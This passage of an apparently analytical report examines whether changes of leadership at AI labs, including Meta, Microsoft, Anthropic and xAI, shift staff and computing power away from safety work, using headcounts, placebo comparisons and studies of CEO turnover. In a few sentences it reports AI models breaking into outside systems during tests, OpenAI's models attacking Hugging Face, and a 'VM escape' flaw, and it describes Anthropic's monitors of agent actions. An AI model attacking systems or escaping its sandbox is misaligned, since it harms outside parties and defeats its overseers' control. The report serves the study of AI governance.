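More capable models explain more of the details. Meta's framework ties safeguards to what a model can do, so the high chemical and biological rating in April and the high cyber rating in July required extra protections no matter who was in charge. New products also led to more safety work. Meta tested agents more thoroughly once developers could connect Muse Spark to other software. In September it launched an agent, also called Muse, and a vice president in Wang's division published a long account of its protections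 (Sheasha, 2026, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*). The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts* describes an "extensive effort" to make the agent safe before release. That effort was needed. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta hurried to repair a flaw that could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases. A company that wants people to trust an agent with their messages has a commercial reason to do this work, even if its leaders dismiss warnings of catastrophe.

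California law probably explains some of what Meta published. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and Meta's promises to brief the authorities on internal risks and protect whistleblowers look like preparation for legal duties. But a duty to publish can't explain the fall in harmful actions between April and July, and Meta wrote its first framework before the law existed.

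LeCun's departure explains the least. Meta adopted its first catastrophic-risk policy while he was there, and he had no known power to block a second one. His absence might have made a difference only to the addition of loss of control of AI as a risk. An early draft of the first policy that covered this risk, with objections from LeCun or FAIR, would be strong evidence that he had kept it out. Without such evidence, the new models' greater independence is enough to explain the addition.

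Zuckerberg stayed in charge of Meta throughout, but he may have changed his mind about superintelligence. In July 2025 he wrote that it was "in sight" and that AI systems had begun to show glimpses of improving themselves (Goldman, 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*). In the same post, he warned that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. If he had come to believe this, he had a reason both to hire Wang and to pay for more safety work, so his change of mind would be a confounder.

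## What does Microsoft show about cuts made without a new chief?

Microsoft closed one of its responsible AI teams in March 2023 without a change of chief executive, as Satya Nadella had held the job for nine years. A year later, still under Nadella, it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind cofounder known for his warnings about AI, to run a new AI division. Given those warnings, he might have been expected to add safety staff.

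### The end of the ethics and society team

Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the ethics and society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The Office of Responsible AI wrote Microsoft's general rules, and this team helped product designers apply them. It also invented a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might harm people. The team worked on responsible AI, and none of the projects Platformer describes was alignment research.

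In October 2022 a reorganisation left the team with about seven people. Most of the others moved elsewhere in Microsoft. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, then met the team, and Platformer obtained a recording. Montgomery said that pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because "the pressures remain the same", but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear.

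On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating their team after all. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time, which may explain the date. The layoffs don't explain the reorganisation in October 2022, which came before them and before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The recording is better evidence of motive than most of what is known about the other companies. Montgomery was talking to his own staff and named the executives who wanted to move faster. A manager delivering bad news has a reason to blame his superiors, but Microsoft did have a commercial incentive. It had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

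The team had also raised awkward questions about OpenAI's technology. In 2022 it wrote a memo on Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft tool that makes pictures with an OpenAI model. Tests had shown that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in a few countries without doing either. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the memo. Both accounts may be accurate, since the company could have made other changes.

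The October reorganisation split the team among other teams, whereas the March closure was a cut. Platformer gives no headcount for the weeks just before October, so the team may already have shrunk well below 30 by then.

### Was the total growing, as Microsoft said?

Microsoft replied that it had been adding responsible AI staff for six years, both in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the growing investment "at times has meant adjusting team structures to be more effective". A company can close one team while adding responsible AI staff overall, so the reply doesn't contradict Platformer's report.

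Microsoft published the first staff figures seven weeks later. Natasha Crampton, who ran its Office of Responsible AI, wrote in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. She said that closing the team had affected seven people and that Microsoft had earlier moved other members into its user research and design teams.

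The company then began to publish annual reports. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) reports an increase from 350 to more than 400 people in the second half of 2023. The governance sections of the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describe who oversees the work and report how many operations the company's AI Red Team carried out, but they give no new headcount.

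| Published | Responsible AI staff | Full time | Red-team operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | nearly 350 | 129 | not given |
| May 2024 | over 400 | more than half | not given |
| 2025 | no total in governance section | not given | 67 in 2024 |
| 2026 | no total in governance section | not given | over 100 in 2025 |

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) gives the full-time figure for 2024 and adds that the new members included existing employees as well as new hires. The number of full-time staff rose by over 70, from 129 to more than 200, an increase of at least 55 per cent. The whole group grew by only about 58, so Microsoft must have moved some part-time members to full-time work or replaced them with full-time staff.

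These figures support Microsoft's reply for the year after the closure, but they are less useful for the period the reply was about. Crampton wrote that the number had grown since 2017 but gave no earlier total, so the figures can't show whether it fell during the winter when Microsoft closed the ethics and society team.

*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues that the total was small for such a large company. The centre treated the 400 people as about 300 full-time jobs, compared them with 7,133 AI employees counted in March 2023, and concluded that at most 4 per cent of Microsoft's AI workforce worked on responsibility. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's responsible AI group includes people in policy and sales, who may not be among the 7,133.

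The 129 full-time staff of spring 2023 equalled 1.8 per cent of the same workforce count. That share probably held steady or rose by the following spring. For it to have fallen, Microsoft's AI workforce would have had to grow by more than 55 per cent, to over 11,000, which was possible during an AI boom but less likely.

The only evidence for later years is of activity. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, as well as more than 450 uses it considered sensitive. It had also simplified the process so that employees answer a few factual questions and software directs them to the relevant requirements. Microsoft may therefore not have needed to add reviewers to handle more reviews.

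A total also can't show whether specialists keep their influence once a company spreads them among product teams. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Meyer that Microsoft's approach was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre. The company kept other central groups, including Crampton's office and the red team. But their reviewers check a product against requirements, whereas the ethics and society team had worked with designers who were still deciding what to build.

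### Why Microsoft works as a placebo case

Microsoft got rid of a whole team without a change of leadership, which makes it a placebo case for the effect of leadership changes. In a drug trial, some patients receive a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, to show how many would have recovered without the drug. Researchers who study past events do something similar when they look for an effect where the supposed cause was absent, as Jones and Olken did when they assigned false dates to leaders' deaths.

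If Suleyman had joined in September 2022 instead of March 2024, outsiders would have seen the team drastically cut one month after a new head of AI arrived and eliminated within six months. Without the recording, many would have blamed him, even though Nadella and Scott would have been applying the same pressure.

The frequency of such cuts determines how much a closure reveals about a new leader. In this invented example, an observer starts by thinking that a new leader is equally likely to be hostile to a safety team or indifferent to it. A hostile leader has a 60 per cent chance of closing the team within a year. Under an indifferent leader, the team faces only the ordinary risk of closure that it would face without a new leader. If the team closes, the odds that the leader was hostile are:

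odds after closure = odds before × P(closure if hostile) / P(closure if indifferent)

| Ordinary risk of closure in a year | Odds that the leader was hostile | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 30% | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Microsoft's closure of its ethics team suggests that the risk of such cuts is well above zero even without a change of chief executive. So does Meta's decision to break up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, when Mark Zuckerberg had been in charge for almost two decades. But these cases can't show how high the risk is, because breaking up a team attracts attention, while a year in which a company keeps both its chief executive and its ethics staff rarely does. A fair estimate would have to count those years too.

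The comparison with Microsoft weakens the case for blaming a new leader most when the team reviews products that the company is in a hurry to sell, as Google's Responsible Innovation team did. It is less relevant to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied future systems and competed with other researchers for computing power.

Microsoft's leaders still influenced what happened to the team. Nadella set the company's direction on responsible AI in 2016, according to its 2024 report, and by 2022 he was pressing for speed. His priorities may have changed, or he may have thought that product teams could handle the ethical work themselves. Because the cut happened without a change of leader, a cut soon after an appointment is weak evidence against the person appointed.

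### What changed after Suleyman arrived?

Suleyman came to Microsoft from Inflection, an AI start-up he had cofounded, and brought many of its staff with him. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he had argued that containing AI and other powerful technologies was one of the great problems of the age. His new division at Microsoft was responsible for consumer products, including the Copilot chatbot.

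The staff totals can't show whether Suleyman brought more people into safety work, because the last one is for the end of 2023, about three months before he arrived. How Microsoft organised responsible AI changed little. Crampton was still chief responsible AI officer in 2026. She had reported to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in 2023, and Smith and Scott still led the council that oversees the programme. Suleyman therefore seems to have had little direct control over Microsoft's main responsible AI staff.

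This arrangement has an advantage over Meta's, where the head of the lab also approves its releases. Microsoft's red team works independently of the product teams, and the Office of Responsible AI is outside Suleyman's division. But the programme still has conflicts of interest, because Scott, one of the two executives whose demands for speed Montgomery described, helps lead the council.

In February 2025 Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework for models whose abilities could threaten national security or public safety. Suleyman had been at Microsoft for almost a year, but the framework grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the company signed with 15 other organisations in May 2024. Meta's framework, also published in February 2025, grew out of the same commitments, despite Yann LeCun's doubts. The commitments explain both frameworks better than Suleyman's or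 LeCun's opinions do.

Microsoft revised its framework in early 2026 to explain how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control. It attributes the revision to new regulatory requirements and to outside and internal feedback, although the revision sounds like Suleyman's concern with containment. Microsoft says the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy".

His division may have had more influence on a new policy on sensitive interactions. The policy requires Microsoft's developers to discourage human-like behaviour in chatbots and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protections for young people. But Copilot's popularity as a source of personal and medical advice would have given Microsoft a reason to adopt it under any head of consumer AI.

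### The superintelligence team and the code of conduct

Suleyman's job changed once Microsoft was free to compete with OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that the companies' earlier agreement had barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and limited the computing power it could use to train a model. After they renegotiated, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Karén Simonyan, the division's chief scientist, and other core researchers would shift their focus to the new team.

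In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman described the goal as AI "within limits" that would tend to specialise in particular fields and would not be highly autonomous. Building narrower systems could reduce the danger even without a large safety staff. But the transparency report for 2026 describes one of the division's models, MAI-Thinking-1, as general-purpose, so Microsoft has built broader systems despite its preference for specialised ones.

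In the announcement, Suleyman also said he wanted to keep humanity in control while "accelerating our path" towards solving global problems. On the division's website, he calls its staff a "small but exceptional team" with a mission to build "the safest, most capable systems" that keep people in control. Outsiders can't tell from this how many of the staff work on alignment and how many work on making the models more capable.

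By September 2026, Suleyman was leading AI model development at Microsoft, according to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026). That month he published a draft code of conduct for the company's own models. The 37-page code is meant to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Under the code, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the rules as a failure.

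The code is the clearest sign of Suleyman's influence. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) says Microsoft had been preparing it for five to six months, so work began in March or April, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack can't have prompted the code, though it may have affected its contents or publication date. However, Anthropic had written a similar document for Claude years earlier, and a company that starts training its own advanced models needs some account of how they should behave.

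Suleyman also told Herrera that labs should tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. He pointed out several obstacles to placing independent evaluators inside companies, such as finding a neutral one, and declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety agreement then under discussion. By December he was more categorical. "If we can't align it we should not build it," he said in an interview quoted by The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

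Applying that principle could be very expensive for Microsoft, which might have to abandon a model after paying to train it. OpenAI accepted such a loss when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The public record of Suleyman's time at Microsoft includes strong statements and a detailed draft, but no figures for extra staff or computing power he obtained for alignment.

### Does Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI hide the answer?

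For Suleyman's first 20 months or so, Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models. OpenAI's researchers did the alignment work on those models during training, while Microsoft's staff tested the finished models and added safeguards such as filters. A small alignment effort at Microsoft would be weak evidence of Suleyman's priorities, because the company had few large models of its own to align.

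The dependence also means that Microsoft's figures leave out part of the safety work behind its products. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team two months after Suleyman's arrival. If that weakened research that later models relied on, it could have affected Microsoft's customers without any change in Microsoft's headcount. Microsoft is therefore not an independent comparison for OpenAI in those years.

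The new agreement allowed Microsoft to train larger models, so it needed more people to align and test them, whoever was in charge. An increase in safety staff after November 2025 could be due to Suleyman's convictions or to the larger models, and comparing staff counts before and after that date would not separate the two.

The share of the superintelligence team's people and computing power that goes to alignment would be more informative than a headcount. Meta's lab is a possible comparison because it was also reorganised around superintelligence in 2025, under a leader who had written about the risks. If Microsoft gave alignment a much larger share than Meta did at a similar stage, Suleyman's views would become a more plausible explanation. Budget requests would be even more informative, especially one in which Suleyman asked Nadella to delay a model so that researchers could spend more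 time on controlling it.

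## What happened at labs whose leaders stayed?

Microsoft cut its ethics team without replacing its chief executive, but at the time it relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models. Anthropic under Dario Amodei and xAI under Elon Musk train their own models, so they are more comparable to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic and xAI started with very different amounts of safety work, so it is more useful to compare each lab with its own starting point than with the other.

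### Did Anthropic's safety teams grow?

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). By November 2026 the company employed more than 5,000 people. It gave no figure for safety staff in the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs.

Most of the evidence suggests that safety work at Anthropic has grown. The institute's count of the company's safety papers almost tripled between 2023 and 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that in July 2026 the company was recruiting analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that in November it planned to move more than 100 additional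 engineers to safety work. If they all come from other teams, the share of employees working on safety will rise by about two percentage points.

That share may still have fallen since 2021, because Anthropic began with a group of safety-minded researchers and has since hired thousands of other people. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

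Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that the percentage understates the effort because safety research usually needs less computing power than training an advanced model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A single week can't show a trend, but the figure will become useful if the company repeats the measurement in the same way.

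Software now does some of the safety work too. One system checks each action Anthropic's AI agents try to take before it is carried out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks, and the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. Anthropic could therefore greatly expand its monitoring without hiring anyone. Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of research, since Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

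### The promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. It included Anthropic's best-known safety commitment, which was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready (original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

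Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The company argued that some of its promises made sense only if competitors matched them, because otherwise it would fall behind and less careful companies would lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also turned some planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including Security Level 4, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights against theft.

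In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports, reviews by outsiders and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals. All three were still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as of version 3.4 on 8 July.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The revision therefore didn't take staff or computing power away from safety work, but it did change who decides when to pause. Missing safeguards were supposed to lead to a pause under the old policy whether or not the company's leaders wanted one, while now the leaders have to choose to pause.

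Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. The employee who led the revision disagreed, writing in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts" and that the change would reduce risk. This employee, who worked on safety, reported having pushed for it for about a year. The change therefore began as an internal campaign, under a chief executive who had been there when the company made the original promise.

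The Roadmap has produced at least one result. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as many serious weaknesses as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but outsiders can follow up a dated target more easily than a general promise to invest in safety.

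### Resignations and a delay at Anthropic

Anthropic also lost safety staff in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit in September and accused the company of recklessly continuing to develop advanced AI. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside the company's San Francisco headquarters.

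Two resignations at a company of this size are weak evidence that its safety teams were shrinking. Coxon objected to Anthropic's whole strategy, whereas Jan Leike complained that his team at OpenAI couldn't get enough computing power. A lab can lose safety researchers who think it should stop even while it hires others.

Eleven days after the protest, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails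 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes another experiment: Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic may still have raised its standards partly because its models had broken into outside systems during tests earlier that year, as OpenAI's and Meta's had.

Estimates of what the delay achieves vary widely. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. In the same model, the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI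 research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress.

Six weeks without a new model may cost a company a lot of money and still do little to slow the technology. How much the security and alignment teams get done before January matters more for safety allocation.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), raised the more basic doubt that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and be moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Training schedules from before the decision would show whether that's true. The planned transfer of 100 engineers counts against it, since an ordinary gap between training runs wouldn't require one.

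The delay also surprised people who had read the company's plans. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the investor prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Mowshowitz also noted that a special class of shares leaves the founders largely in control after the listing. Under the same leaders, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February and held back a training run in November.

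### xAI under Musk

Musk stayed at xAI, but six of its 12 co-founders had left by 12 February 2026, five of them within a year, according to *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (Curry, 2026). One was Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that at least six other researchers left within a few weeks.

Musk merged xAI with SpaceX that same month. In March another co-founder left, and Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up" (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). Miller's *Elon Musk Restructures xAI Amid Key Departures and Upcoming IPO* (2026) reported that two founding members remained.

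Former xAI employees said the company had gutted its safety function, according to Particle.news' *xAI Founder Exodus Deepens After SpaceX Merger and Musk’s Reorg*. Musk told staff about four product areas after the reorganisation: the Grok chatbot, coding, image generation, and a project called Macrohard. None of them is a safety group, although safety staff could work inside any of them. The claim is plausible but hard to measure. xAI had reported only four safety staff in the summer of 2025, so closing the whole function might have removed only a handful of people, even though it would have been a total loss proportionally.

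xAI's published policy followed a different course. The company issued a draft safety framework in February 2025 and a full version that August. California law now requires such frameworks, so having one is weak evidence that anyone at xAI has the time and authority to carry it out.

The exits may also have an innocent explanation. The merger gave staff SpaceX shares, and Particle.news reports that the money from these shares was helping them start their own companies. Ba thanked Musk on leaving. Whatever the reason for the departure, a lab that loses its head of safety has to replace that person or do less safety work.

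The merger and Ba's exit also make xAI a poor example of stable leadership. Musk stayed in charge, but a merger and the departure of the person in charge of safety both count as leadership changes at other labs. If xAI's safety work shrank in early 2026, subtracting that decline from another lab's could hide part of the effect the comparison is meant to measure. xAI also can't serve as a comparison for OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023, because it was only a few months old and had no useful record from before the crisis.

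### Staff who change labs

Anthropic has a longer record. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it after leaving in 2020 and 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice president of safety and policy, according to Contrary Research. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman.

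Anthropic, the main comparison lab for OpenAI, exists because of an earlier dispute over OpenAI's leadership. Many of the people most worried about safety left OpenAI for Anthropic, so fewer remained to object when OpenAI's priorities later changed.

More researchers moved after the crisis of 2023, when several safety leaders at OpenAI lost influence or resources.

| Person | Left | Went to | Date |
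|---|---|---|---|
| Dario and Daniela Amodei and five others | OpenAI | Anthropic, as founders | 2020–2021 |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | May 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence, as a founder | June 2024 |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic | August 2024 |
| John Schulman | Anthropic | Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company | February 2025 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | OpenAI, to lead Preparedness | February 2026 |

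Schulman spent only about six months at Anthropic, so a count at the end of 2024 would include him there, but one in spring 2025 would not. People also move to OpenAI, as Scandinaro did.

### How one move counts twice

Moves like these distort a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose that lab A has 50 safety researchers and lab B has 40. Lab A's chief executive leaves, and ten of its researchers go to lab B. Lab A now has 40 and lab B has 50. Lab A was ten ahead and is now ten behind, so the gap has changed by 20:

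(40 − 50) − (50 − 40) = −20

Ten people moved from lab A to lab B. The estimate is 20 because it includes both lab A's loss and lab B's gain, but the two labs together still have 90 people.

The result depends on where people go.

| Where ten researchers from lab A go | Lab A | Lab B | Gap between A and B | Field as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B | −10 | +10 | −20 | 0 |
| A new safety company | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
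| Jobs outside AI safety | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Leike's move belongs in the first row and Sutskever's in the second, if Safe Superintelligence counts as part of the field. The gap between the labs is largest in the first row, where the field has lost nobody, and smaller in the third, where it has lost ten people. Using the gap to measure how much safety research the world has lost would therefore wrongly rank the first case as worse than the third.

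Using more comparison labs reduces the error. If lab B is one of five and the other four don't change, the average gain is two people and the estimate is −12. But there are few large labs, and people who leave over safety don't spread evenly among them.

Another remedy is to leave the ten newcomers out of lab B's count, which brings the estimate back to −10. That is right only if lab B would otherwise have left those jobs unfilled. If it had planned to hire ten people that year and could have found them elsewhere, it would have grown to 50 anyway. Its growth is then a fair guide to what lab A might have done under its old leader, and −20 is the better estimate. The field may also have lost something in this case, because ten other candidates did not get those jobs. An investigator would need lab B's hiring plan from before the departures to choose between the two estimates.

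Labs influence one another even when nobody moves. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies then become more interested in it. He has a reason to believe in his own strategy, but if he is even partly right, some of the safety work at OpenAI and Google is a response to decisions at Anthropic. Other labs also influence Anthropic, since its revised policy has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. According to Deutscher, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote within hours of Amodei's November essay that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its own next model.

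### Does the work survive a move?

Counting people across the field assumes that a researcher is as useful at one lab as at another. For alignment research, this is often roughly true. Leike could move to Anthropic and resume work on supervising very capable AI systems within weeks, and any lab can use a method once he publishes it. He may have achieved more at Anthropic if it gave him the computing power that OpenAI had refused.

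But he couldn't take OpenAI's unreleased models or unpublished results with him, and most of his team of about 25 didn't follow him. A group that has spent a year building its own tools and experiments can lose months of work when it breaks up, even if every member soon finds another job in the same field.

Catastrophic-risk evaluation suffers more when staff change labs. An evaluator who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic can test Claude for help with biological weapons but can no longer test OpenAI's next model before its release or argue for delaying it. If the lab that lost the evaluator is the more careless of the two, the move may make the public less safe even though the field's headcount is unchanged.

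A new job doesn't guarantee influence either. Scandinaro left Anthropic and gained authority over OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks, but moved to other work within about six months. Sutskever gained full control over his research at Safe Superintelligence but gave up any say over ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using.

Outside evaluators might make up for part of this loss. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and he wants the law to require this of every company building the most advanced models. A researcher who resigned from one lab could then return to inspect its models without working for its chief executive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says these evaluators will verify safety practices and report incidents, but it doesn't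 give them the power to stop a release.

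## Could competition explain the changes instead?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and Microsoft closed its ethics team, though neither company had changed leaders. At both companies, people involved in the decision said the company couldn't risk moving slowly. Commercial shocks, meaning sudden changes in a lab's competitive or financial position, may also explain what happened at labs whose leaders did change.

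A shock such as a failed model may be a confounder, causing a lab both to remove its chief executive and to move people and computing power away from safety. In that case, keeping the old leader would not have saved the safety teams.

A shock can also harm safety work by affecting who is appointed leader. The parent company might choose a successor who promises to go faster, and that person might then cut safety work that another leader would have kept.

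### Do commercial shocks cost leaders their jobs?

At ordinary companies, boards dismiss more chief executives when the whole industry does badly. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan's study of 875 dismissals, found that the probability of a dismissal doubled when an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th.

Most of the effect fell on chief executives who were already doing worse than their peers. Jenter and Kanaan consider several possible explanations. Boards may blame executives for bad luck, or a downturn may expose weaknesses that went unnoticed in good times. In an industry with only a few firms, an executive's decisions also affect competitors' results, so those results are partly within the executive's control.

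*Robust Models of CEO Turnover* (Fee, Hadlock and colleagues, 2015) disputes the finding. Its analysis reproduces an effect of industry share returns only with particular choices of method. One difficulty is deciding who was dismissed. Researchers often rely on press reports, and journalists may be quicker to call a departure forced when the company has done badly. If the press gives no reason, a common rule counts a chief executive who leaves before age 60 as dismissed and anyone older as retired.

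This dispute matters less for AI labs, because Fee and colleagues agree that a company's own poor performance makes a change of chief executive more likely. AI was booming between 2022 and 2026, and a lab's setback usually meant it had fallen behind its rivals.

A study of import tariffs comes closer to the position of a lab with a strong new competitor. *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* (Dasgupta, Li and Wang, 2014) examined American industries that large tariff cuts had exposed to foreign firms. Over the next five years, the likelihood that a firm would change its chief executive rose by five percentage points, compared with an average of 15 per cent. The published version, *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and Forced CEO Turnover* (2018), also finds that more chief executives were dismissed after the cuts.

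Firms that dismissed their chief executive later did better than similar firms that hadn't. Dasgupta and colleagues warn against crediting the new executives, because competition may have pushed the firms both to change leaders and to improve in other ways. For the same reason, a cut in safety work under a new leader may not be that leader's doing.

Departures that look voluntary can follow a shock too. *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2020) estimates that far more chief executives left because their company did poorly than were officially dismissed.

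### Matching shocks to leadership changes

The link between competitive shock and reorganisation is clearest at Google in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google soon asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*). By 21 December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red" (Hemmadi, 2022, *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*). Cai writes in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that Sundar Pichai announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind after ChatGPT had caught Google off guard.

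Three years later the roles were reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. On 1 December, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI in a memo, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), reprinted from the Financial Times, describes how this competition affected research at OpenAI.

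| Nearest commercial shock | Change at the company | Sources for dates | Reported link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rush to ship OpenAI's models, autumn 2022 | Ethics team cut in October 2022 and closed on 6 March 2023; same chief executive | Platformer | Strong: a manager cited the rush in a recorded meeting |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022; Google's code red, December | Brain and DeepMind merge, 20 April 2023 | Tabahriti; Hemmadi; Alba and Love | Strong: Cai connects the merger to ChatGPT |
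| No known setback | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 17 November 2023 | Court testimony and press reports | None: directors cited honesty and oversight |
| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025; Llama 4, April 2025 | Meta splits its AI teams, 27 May 2025, and hires Alexandr Wang in June | Public model releases; Axios for May | Partial: Axios names OpenAI, Google and ByteDance as rivals, but not DeepSeek |
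| Gemini 3, November 2025; OpenAI's code red, 1 December | OpenAI closes Mission Alignment and appoints a new head of Preparedness, February 2026; same chief executive | Cai; Bloomberg | Partial: The Irish Times links competition to research cuts, but not to these two changes |
| OpenAI's preparations for a share listing, 2026 | Safety teams move under a research head, July 2026 | WIRED for July | Partial: the Financial Times linked the listing to later changes at Preparedness |
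| Gemini 3.5 Pro misses dates in June and mid-July 2026 | Demis Hassabis steps down, 5 August; responsibility team due to move in early September | Nolan; Cai; DIGITIMES | Disputed: Google denies it |

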